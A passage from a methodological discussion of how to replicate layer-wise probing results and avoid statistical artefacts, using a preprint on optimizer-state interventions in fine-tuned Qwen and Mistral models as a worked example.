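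The result can depend on which dataset supplies the centres. The version described on RDocumentation, a reference site for the R programming language, therefore splits the data repeatedly, predicts each half from the other, and averages the results. One can also calculate the share of stable pairs for a single input. A low value often means that the input lies near a boundary between clusters, so its membership in an ambiguous group is unreliable.

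### Scoring a decision on the other bank

All these measures count a disagreement about a trivial choice as much as one about a disastrous choice. To see whether the groups improve decisions, one can choose each group's best action on one bank, score it on the other, and then reverse the roles. Let $w_G$ be the share of inputs in group $G$, and $\bar g_1(G)$ and $\bar g_2(G)$ the group's average action gap in each bank. If blocking counts as zero, the value of choosing on bank 1 and scoring on bank 2 is

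$$V_{1 \to 2} = \sum_{G:\ \bar g_1(G) > 0} w_G\, \bar g_2(G).$$

Here is an example with three groups:

| Group | Share of inputs | Average gap, bank 1 | Average gap, bank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | +0.30 | +0.20 |
| Q | 30% | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| R | 20% | −0.40 | −0.30 |

The policy chosen using bank 1 allows P and Q. On bank 1, it gains $0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18$ over blocking everything, but on bank 2 it gains only $0.10 - 0.03 = 0.07$. The policy chosen using bank 2 allows only P and gains 0.15 on bank 1. The average of the two cross-scored gains, 0.07 and 0.15, is 0.11.

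The groups are useful only if this beats a policy that ignores them. Allowing everything is better than blocking everything on both banks. It gains 0.10 on bank 1 and 0.01 on bank 2, an average of 0.055, so distinguishing the groups adds another 0.055.

When the banks share their inputs, the same method can test whether a group is ambiguous at all. Noise in the measured gaps can make identical inputs seem to need different actions. Suppose every input in a group has a true gap of zero, but each bank independently measures it as $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. In a single bank, the averages $a$ and $b$ from the earlier formula are both about 0.5, so taking one action for the whole group seems to lose 0.5 per input. Choosing each input's action on bank 1 and scoring it on bank 2 gives an average gain of zero, because the apparent ambiguity came only from noise.

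### What creates false agreement

Near-duplicate prompts make two sets less independent than they look. If a researcher randomly splits 100 pairs of almost identically worded prompts into two sets of 100 prompts, about half of the prompts in each set will have a near copy in the other. A rule can then do well on the target set because near copies of its prompts were in the set used to form the rule. To prevent this, researchers should keep each family of similar prompts in a single set, including pairs like the questions about 13 and 14. They should also use the family as the unit when computing confidence intervals, since 1,000 prompts made from 20 templates provide far fewer than 1,000 independent pieces of evidence about wording.

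A shared template can create agreement even without near copies. Mendi and Bent noticed that their examples of when to speak came from constructed scenarios, while many examples of when to stay silent came from ordinary dialogue. A probe could therefore succeed on new conversations from the same two sources just by recognising the source. To check for this, they compared examples within one kind of scenario and trained a second classifier on the text alone. Before the model had reasoned, the probe's AUROC was 0.664 and the text classifier's was 0.631, so the activations were only slightly more predictive than the text. After reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.976.

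Choosing the layer on the evaluation data inflates that layer's score. For example, if 18 layers contain no information about the action, and their measured AUROCs vary independently around 0.5 with a standard error of 0.05, the best layer will score about 0.59 on average. Neighbouring layers have correlated errors, which makes the inflation smaller but doesn't remove it.

Mendi and Bent avoided this with nested selection. They set aside 30 per cent of the examples, chose the best layer by cross-validation on the other 70 per cent, and only then scored that layer on the examples set aside. A study of ambiguous groups can choose distances, thresholds and numbers of clusters in the same way. Shuffling the labels is a useful additional check. In a task with five categories, where chance was 0.20, Mendi and Bent's probes still scored about 0.29 on shuffled labels, so a score of 0.29 on the real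 labels would not have been evidence of a real signal.

A few groups will look mixed by chance even if the model refuses every input with the same probability. Selecting groups on both banks together can make this noise look reproducible. Suppose that probability is 20 per cent, and each of 100 groups has ten inputs in each bank. About three groups will have at least 8 refusals among their 20 pooled inputs. If a researcher keeps only those groups, their refusal rate will average around 40 per cent or more in each bank, so the banks will seem to agree. In a third bank, the same groups would average about 20 per cent.

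This fall is regression to the mean. Extreme measurements tend to include errors that made them more extreme, and those errors don't recur. It affects real groups too. If the average minority share is 20 per cent and half of the measured variation between groups is real, a group measured at 40 per cent should show about 30 per cent on new data, so a fall to 30 per cent would be a successful replication.

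Regression to the mean can also make a deeper layer seem to resolve ambiguity. When inputs have shallow scores very close to zero, this is partly due to errors in the fitted predictor. Another predictor with different errors will tend to score these inputs further from zero, even if it reads the same layer. A fair comparison therefore compares the deeper readout with a shallow predictor refitted on other development data, rather than with the scores used to select the inputs.

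### A frozen test on withheld entities

Yang's study shows how a result can pass one kind of replication and fail another. It doesn't look for ambiguous groups, but for a fixed rule that predicts how an action changes a model's internal vector. The prompts describe containers that are empty or hold one of four colours, and the five actions empty a container or fill it with a colour. For each action, Yang fitted an affine map,

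$$A(h) = Wh + b,$$

from the vector at the prompt's last token before the action to the vector after it. The error is the distance between the predicted and actual vectors, divided by the distance that the vector really moved. Predicting no change gives an error of 1.

Yang fixed the passing threshold at 0.50 in advance, then fitted the maps on containers A to D, chose their settings on E, and tested them on F and G. All three sets used the same two templates and the same five states, so the main test covered new containers but not new wording. Five actions and three generated datasets gave 15 results per layer.

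At layer 28 of 36, the average error was 0.519 and only 4 of the 15 results passed. All 15 would have passed with a threshold of 0.58, but Yang kept the original threshold and recorded the claim as unsupported. Maps fitted and cross-validated within the test containers had an average error of 0.398, and all 15 passed. So the test containers had a regular pattern of their own, but the rule learned on the old containers did not capture it well enough.

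After seeing these results, Yang refitted the maps on containers A to E. The error fell to 0.474 and 14 of 15 results passed. Yang reports this refit as a description and leaves the original verdict unchanged. Applying the maps for two actions in succession failed under both fits, with errors of 0.811 and 0.798. Applying only the second map gave a smaller error of 0.685.

A probe at layer 28 read the container's state correctly 83 per cent of the time, against 21 per cent with random labels, so the failure doesn't mean that the layer lacked the information. Yang also ran the procedure on artificial data that followed an exact rule, and it passed with almost no error, so a simple mistake in the code is unlikely to explain the failure. However, the test can miss deliberate distortions of that data, and even the strongest ones caused a failure in only 23 of 30 cases.

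The shallow layers did better on new containers, with an average error of 0.299 at layer 4 and 0.347 at layer 16, and every result passed. Yet replacing the last token's vector at these layers had no detectable effect on the model's answer, while the same replacement at layer 28 shifted the answer's score by about 2.3 logits. A pattern at a shallow layer can therefore recur on withheld inputs without affecting the action through the token position where researchers measured it.

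The shallow pattern also depended on the form of the prompt. When Yang inserted 64 tokens of neutral text before the question, the error at layer 4 rose to 0.434, and no dataset passed for all five actions. For two successive actions in held-out templates, the errors at the shallow layers exceeded 1.33, which is worse than predicting no change. Testing only new containers would not have revealed this dependence on prompt form.

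### Checklist for a layer-wise study

1. **Name the claim.** Say whether it concerns these inputs, this source of inputs, other templates or other models, and collect the data that this claim requires.
2. **Define the action.** Choose between the model's action and the best action, fix the decoding rule, and measure noisy outcomes more than once per input.
3. **Split by family.** Keep near duplicates, matched pairs and prompts about the same entity in one set. Withhold at least one whole template.
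4. **Choose everything on the development set.** This includes the layer, position, readout, distance, threshold, number of clusters and smallest acceptable group. Use nested selection if you compare several layers.
5. **Write down what counts as success.** Record the numerical values before opening the target set.
6. **Test the procedure itself.** Repeat the clustering on identical inputs, run it with shuffled actions, and run it on artificial data that contains groups you planted.
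7. **Compare with the text.** Check whether a classifier that sees only the words finds the same groups.
8. **Apply the rule once to the target set.** Report the size, minority share and preferred action of every group, with uncertainty calculated over families.
9. **Use a measure that fits the data.** For shared inputs, report the Jaccard overlap with its chance level, Scott's pi or the adjusted Rand index. For separate inputs, report group properties and prediction strength.
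10. **Score decisions across banks.** Choose actions on one bank and score them on the other in both directions, and compare the result with a single action for all inputs.
11. **Repeat the whole procedure on another model.** Refit the readout and thresholds on that model's development data, and count models or training runs, not prompts, as the replicates.
12. **Report what failed.** List every layer and setting you tried, and label any analysis that you designed after seeing the target results.

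## What did a test with a frozen threshold and two independent banks find?

Wang's *Revelation Control*, a single-author preprint from August 2026, uses a frozen threshold to look for ambiguous groups and checks them on two independent banks. Its shallow representation is how a saved training state responds to 4 further training updates, and its deeper one is the response to 8. Neither is a layer of a network, so the results can show how such a test works and where it can mislead, but not what early layers represent.

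### The training states and the two actions

Wang fine-tuned two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Each input is a complete training state saved during fine-tuning, including the weights and the optimizer's memory. For each state, the goal is to determine which of two ways of continuing gives the higher utility after 12 more updates.

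The optimizer, AdamW, keeps two running averages for every trainable weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. Each step depends on the first average divided by the square root of the second. The two actions are to leave these averages as they are or to change them without changing that ratio. Wang's companion paper, *Fiber Fingerprints of Hidden Learning-State Dynamics*, proves that such changes exist and that later gradients can expose them.

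Suppose the ratio for one weight is 2/4 and altering the memory makes it 4/8. Both equal 0.5, so they imply the same step. If the next gradient is 8 and the averages decay at the usual rates (0.9 and 0.999), the ratio becomes about 0.65 with the original memory and 0.55 with the altered one, leaving out AdamW's small corrections, so the two versions now train differently.

Wang ran both actions from every state in two banks, each an independent draw of the later training. Every state therefore has an action gap in each bank, which is the utility after altering the memory minus the utility after keeping it. In the previous section's terms, this is a replication with new outcomes for the same inputs.

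The gaps are tiny, so the values below are in units of $10^{-4}$ unless stated otherwise. Wang doesn't convert them into a measure like test accuracy, so we can tell which choice is better but not whether the difference matters in practice.

### How the threshold flags a state

For Qwen, the shallow readout has nine numbers. Three are the starting losses on three sets of data. The other six are the average change per update in each of those losses over 4 updates, measured separately for each of the two actions. A ridge regression (a linear regression that penalises large coefficients), fitted on development states, predicts the action gap from these numbers. A positive prediction means "alter" and a negative one means "keep".

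A state counts as ambiguous if its predicted gap lies within 5.21 of zero. This is the undecided-score procedure described earlier, with a training trial in place of a layer. Wang fixed the threshold before looking at the outcomes after 12 updates.

The deeper readout consists of 24 numbers from an 8-update trial of both actions, and a second ridge regression maps them to a choice of action. Wang compared trials of 2, 4, 6 and 8 updates on development data and chose 8 before the evaluation.

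The frozen threshold flagged 226 of 432 new Qwen states, or 52 per cent, so "ambiguous" here covers the less decided half of the states rather than a few unusually hard cases. Wang gives the threshold to many decimal places but not the rule used to set it, such as a percentile of the development scores.

### The flagged Qwen states

To test whether the flagged states need different actions, Wang used one bank to choose the best single action for the whole group, then used the other to measure the gain from following the 8-update choices instead. The gain was 1.929 with bank 1 used for choosing and bank 2 for measuring, and 1.931 with the banks swapped. The one-sided 95 per cent lower bounds were 0.50 and 1.03, respectively.

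The average of the two directions was 1.93. Its lower bound was 1.10 by a standard t calculation, but 0.65 when Wang resampled the states and chose the single action again each time. The second bound is more cautious because it includes the uncertainty about which single action is better.

The 8-update choices also split the group into states that favoured opposite actions on average, in both banks:

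| Choice after 8 updates | States | Average gap, bank 1 | Average gap, bank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter | 120 | +2.92 | +3.63 |
| Keep | 106 | −4.12 | −2.84 |

The paper gives the average gaps but not the number of states in each row. The counts follow from the two gains, since $3.63 \times 120/226 \approx 1.93$ and $4.12 \times 106/226 \approx 1.93$.

These products also show that the better single action differed between the two banks. Over the whole group, the average gap was about $-0.4$ in bank 1, which favours keeping, and $+0.6$ in bank 2, which favours altering. One direction of the test therefore measured what the 120 "alter" states gained in bank 2, and the other measured what the 106 "keep" states gained in bank 1. Because the two results come from different states in different banks, with standard errors of roughly 0.9 and 0.5, their agreement to within 0.002 is a coincidence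 and is not evidence of the test's precision.

The disagreement also made the comparison somewhat too easy, because in both directions the single action chosen on one bank was the worse one on the other. Comparing each bank with its own best single action would have given gains of about 1.55 in bank 1 and 1.33 in bank 2. Averaging each state's outcomes over the banks and applying the $\min(a,b)$ formula gives 1.63. Wang reports the same figure for this calculation, with a lower bound of 0.60. The gain remains positive under the stricter comparisons, but it is probably closer to 1.5 than to 1.9.

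### Did the deeper trial choose better than the shallow one?

Taking one action for the whole group discards information from the 4-update trial. States with predicted gaps of $+5$ and $-5$ both count as ambiguous, but the shallow regression selects a different action for each. A gain over the best single action therefore doesn't show that the shallow readout had merged states that the deeper one could separate.

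A fairer test compares the 8-update choice with the 4-update choice. Wang did this for all 432 Qwen states by going back to the saved state, taking the chosen action and training for 12 updates. On average, the 8-update choice was worse by 0.004, or $4.0 \times 10^{-7}$ in the original units. The standard error is about 0.22, so a true difference of up to roughly 0.4 in either direction is plausible. Wang therefore calls the result descriptive and doesn't claim the two choices are equally good.

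Within the flagged group, the 8-update readout predicted the size of the action gap better than the 4-update readout did. But the interval for the difference in value between the actions chosen using each readout included zero, and Wang concludes that the shallow choice was already strong. This result illustrates the earlier distinction between estimating an action's value more accurately and choosing a better action.

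On two further sets of 336 Qwen states, the 8-update trial outperformed all 22 simpler alternatives that Wang had specified, by at least 1.21 on one set and 1.49 on the other. The alternatives included always keeping and always altering, but none used a 4-update trial. The result therefore shows that a training trial is informative, but it doesn't show that 4 updates are too few.

### The gain from keeping the tested path

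The paper's main claim of superiority for the 8-update method depends on how it uses its trials. The 4-update method tries both actions, discards both trials and trains the chosen action from the start, which takes $2 \times 4 + 12 = 20$ updates. The 8-update method also tries both actions but then continues the better trial for 4 more updates, which takes $2 \times 8 + 4 = 20$. With the same budget, the 8-update method comes out ahead. Wang splits its advantage into the part due to a better choice and the part due to keeping the tested path:

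| Evaluation | Better choice, after a restart | Keeping the tested path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, first set | −0.004 | +0.90 | +0.90 |
| Qwen, second set | −0.004 | +1.48 | +1.47 |
| Mistral | −0.12 | +3.09 | +2.97 |

Keeping the path accounts for essentially all of the advantage in both models. Wang describes this as the reuse of productive computation. But the chosen action receives 12 updates whether its path is kept or restarted, so a kept path gets no extra training.

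The gain more likely comes from selection. Suppose two runs differ only because one happened to receive more helpful batches of data. Choosing the run that is ahead after 8 updates keeps that lead, while restarting that run on fresh batches loses the lead. The trial would then partly measure how a state responds to one particular sequence of batches, not just a lasting property of the state.

The same explanation would fit another pair of results from Mistral. Averaged over its two banks, the 8-update choice beat the 4-update choice by 2.25, with a lower bound of 1.56, and the two choices differed in at least one bank for 100 of 480 states. But after a restart, the 8-update method's choice was slightly worse than the competing method's, by 0.12. Both results make sense if the first comparison scored each choice on the path it had been tested on, though Wang doesn't test this explanation.

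### Agreement between the Mistral banks

For Mistral, Wang fitted new regressions and a new threshold on 336 development states and then evaluated them on 480 others. The threshold came out at 23.7, about four and a half times as wide as Qwen's. Each bank supplied its own 4-update score, so each flagged its own group:

| | Group flagged by bank A | Group flagged by bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged states, of 480 | 216 | 210 |
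| Both banks favour altering | 88 | 83 |
| Both banks favour keeping | 58 | 58 |
| Remaining states | 70 | 69 |
| Agreement on the better action | 68% | 67% |
| Scott's pi | 0.34 | 0.33 |

The paper does not report the last three rows, but they follow from its counts if no state had a gap of exactly zero. The remaining states then favour altering in one bank and keeping in the other.

In the first group, about 57 per cent of the judgements favour altering. If the two banks' preferences were unrelated, both banks would still favour altering in about 70 states and keeping in about 40. The observed counts are 88 and 58, each 18 higher. Most of the states that look stable could therefore have matched by chance, and only the excess is evidence of lasting preferences.

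The group very probably contains some states where most judgements favour keeping and some where most favour altering. If judgements favoured altering at least half the time in every state, and 57 per cent of all judgements favoured altering, two independent banks could agree on at most 57 per cent of the states. The observed agreement was 68 per cent, which is more than three standard errors higher if the states are independent of one another.

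The disagreements could come from measurement noise around fixed preferences, as in the earlier example with Scott's pi. Or about a third of the states could have a preference that never changes, while the rest are equally likely to favor either action in each bank. Two banks aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

Wang appropriately calls the Mistral counts a descriptive structural check. The counts don't show whether the sign of the 4-update score already separates the 88 states from the 58. If it does, the two groups were not aliased in the shallow trial.

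### Did the banks flag the same states?

The groups contain 216 and 210 states, but their similar sizes don't show that they have the same members. If the two scores were unrelated, the groups would share about $216 \times 210 / 480 \approx 95$ states, for a Jaccard overlap of 0.29. The published counts are compatible with any number of shared states from 0 to 210, or a Jaccard overlap from 0 to 0.97.

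According to the appendix on statistical methods, Wang averaged the two banks' results for each state before calculating the bounds, but neither the appendix nor the description of the protocol gives the number of shared states.

The paper also doesn't report how often the banks agreed about states outside the groups. If the 4-update score measures ambiguity, agreement should be clearly higher for these unflagged states than the 68 per cent found for the flagged ones. If it were also 68 per cent, the score would not be distinguishing ambiguous states from others, and the counts for flagged states alone can't rule that out.

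These omissions matter less for Qwen, where the same fixed group was scored on both banks. But because the group was fixed, the test doesn't show whether a second 4-update trial would have flagged the same states.

### Why a preference can depend on the bank

The companion paper directly tested how the hidden change in the optimizer's memory affects later training. In Mistral, Wang prepared six pairs of training states with matched current steps and exposed each pair to two banks of later gradients. All 12 responses were nonzero. There was no response when the gradients were set to zero, and halving the hidden difference halved the response almost exactly. These results are good evidence that the later gradients reveal a real difference in memory.

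The direction of the response was less consistent. For each of the six pairs, Wang compared the changes in the model's weights under the two banks. The changes pointed in broadly the same direction in four pairs and in opposite directions in two. Six coin flips would give at least four heads 34 per cent of the time, so this result is no evidence of a direction common to both banks, and Wang recorded that claim as unsupported.

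This shows that a training state can contain a hidden difference whose effect depends on the data that come next. It doesn't explain the Mistral disagreements by itself, because a direction in weight space isn't the same as a preference between two actions.

Guo (2026), in *Delayed Optimizer-State Transport Shapes Short-Horizon Training Decisions*, found a similar dependence in a transformer with only 0.3 million parameters. One controller scheduled maths and code training by calculating how the optimizer's memory would affect the next eight updates. Another considered only the immediate effect. They chose different schedules in 60 of 96 cases, and the first controller reached a lower loss in 10 of 12 training histories. When Guo recombined saved states with different future data, the preferred schedule changed because of the interaction between state and data. The best action therefore depends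 on both the state and its next batches, so it will sometimes reverse on a second bank even without measurement error.

The companion paper's other results are mixed. In both models, Wang measured how much of the response to later training lay outside the directions that a chosen set of visible training effects could account for. This share, by squared size, was about 16 per cent at 5 updates and about 13 per cent in a shifted test at 6 updates. Present behaviour therefore reflected only part of what determined later learning, and this finding held up on new training histories.

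Wang also tested whether the order of two training tasks leaves a lasting effect, again with two banks. The average was positive, but its lower bound was below zero, so Wang didn't claim an effect. In a third experiment, on how an order effect grows with the step size, four estimates missed their preset limits by less than 0.0004, and Wang recorded the combined criterion as unmet. Such reporting makes the positive results more credible, but the paper has had only internal review. The test of matched optimizer states covered only Mistral, because Qwen had failed an earlier eligibility check.

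### Is the short trial itself reliable?

A preference may also change between banks because the short trial is a noisy measurement. Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, checked for such noise before interpreting their main result. They trained small networks on a series of tasks, copied each network at several points, and measured how quickly each copy learned a new task in 100 updates. They then repeated some of these trials with different batches.

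For two of the three kinds of new task, the repeats agreed almost perfectly, with intraclass correlations of 0.996 and 0.964. A correlation of 1 would mean that all the variation came from real differences between networks rather than from the repetition. For tasks that conflicted with the current one, the correlation was 0.781, just under the required 0.80. A deliberate change to the networks also had too small an effect on the trial. Hofmann and Mäder therefore recorded their hypothesis as neither supported nor rejected.

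They then averaged three repeats of the conflicting trials, which raised the reliability to 0.940, and used stronger deliberate changes, which the trial detected. They read the main result only after these steps. Adding a summary of a network's training history didn't improve predictions based on its current state, but the estimate was very imprecise because it came from only six test histories.

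*Revelation Control* doesn't report the correlation between the two Mistral banks' 4-update scores. Both banks score the same 480 states, so calculating it would need no new training. A high correlation would suggest that which states are flagged depends on the states themselves, while a low one would mean that it depends largely on the batches used in the trial.

### Stopping after 4 updates

Wang also tested rules that stop after 4 updates when a longer trial seems unlikely to change the choice. For Mistral, one such rule was designed to keep the probability of stopping early and thereby changing the action below 2 per cent. It stopped early in 351 of 960 cases (480 states in each of two banks) and changed the action in 4. The upper confidence bound on the risk was 1.59 per cent in each bank, so the rule met its target.

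The rule's net value was nevertheless slightly negative, at $-0.003$. The largest difference in value that Wang reports for it was about 98. One case of that size moves the average over 960 cases by 0.10, some thirty times the net loss, so a handful of cases determines the sign of the result. This is the gap between frequency and severity discussed earlier.

Another Mistral rule estimated the value of continuing instead of the probability that the action would change. It stopped in 166 of 960 cases, changed the action once and caused no harm. Its net value was $+0.11$, with a lower bound of $+0.006$ after correction for testing two kinds of rule. The comparison favours estimating value directly, though the lower bound is barely above zero.

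For Qwen, a risk-controlled rule stopped for only 4 of 480 states, and a rule that stops so rarely can easily meet a guarantee on risk. The rule changed no actions and had a positive net value, but saved just 0.17 per cent of the updates.

### Running the same design on layers

Most parts of the design have a counterpart for a language model that processes prompts:

| *Revelation Control* | Version for layers |
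|---|---|
| Saved training state | Prompt |
| Response to 4 updates | Readout of a shallow layer |
| Response to 8 updates | Readout of a deeper layer |
| Keep or alter the optimizer's memory | Two final actions, such as running or blocking a command |
| Utility after 12 updates | Measured value of each action |
| Two draws of later training | Two sets of noisy outcomes for the same prompts |
| Cost of further updates | Cost of the remaining layers |

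The banks need the most thought. Greedy decoding repeats the same chosen action, so the design needs best actions whose values vary between runs, for example when an agent carries out a command several times in a simulated environment. Researchers would have to try both actions for every prompt, as Wang did for every training state, to measure the action gap.

Testing whether group membership is stable would also need a different method. In Mistral, each bank produced its own shallow score. A layer gives the same prompt the same vector every time, apart from rounding, so a frozen predictor would flag the same prompts in both banks and the overlap would be 100 per cent by construction. Researchers could instead fit a second predictor on separate development data, or reword the prompts, and then measure the overlap.

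Unlike a longer training trial, a deeper layer can't add new information. It only transforms the full set of vectors at the shallow layer, whereas an 8-update trial observes training that hasn't happened after 4 updates. Any gain from going deeper therefore reflects a difference between two readouts of the same information, and both should get the same amount of development data and equally flexible predictors.

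The comparison should include both the best single action for the group and the shallow predictor's own choice for each flagged prompt. The conclusion from the Qwen results depends on which baseline is used, since the 8-update trial clearly beat the single action but not the shallow choice.

The largest gain in *Revelation Control* has no obvious equivalent in a forward pass. Wang's method runs a separate trial for each action and keeps the one that did better. A model computes its layers once, before either action has been carried out, so there is no tested path to keep. The remaining gain comes from making a better choice, and it was close to zero in both models.
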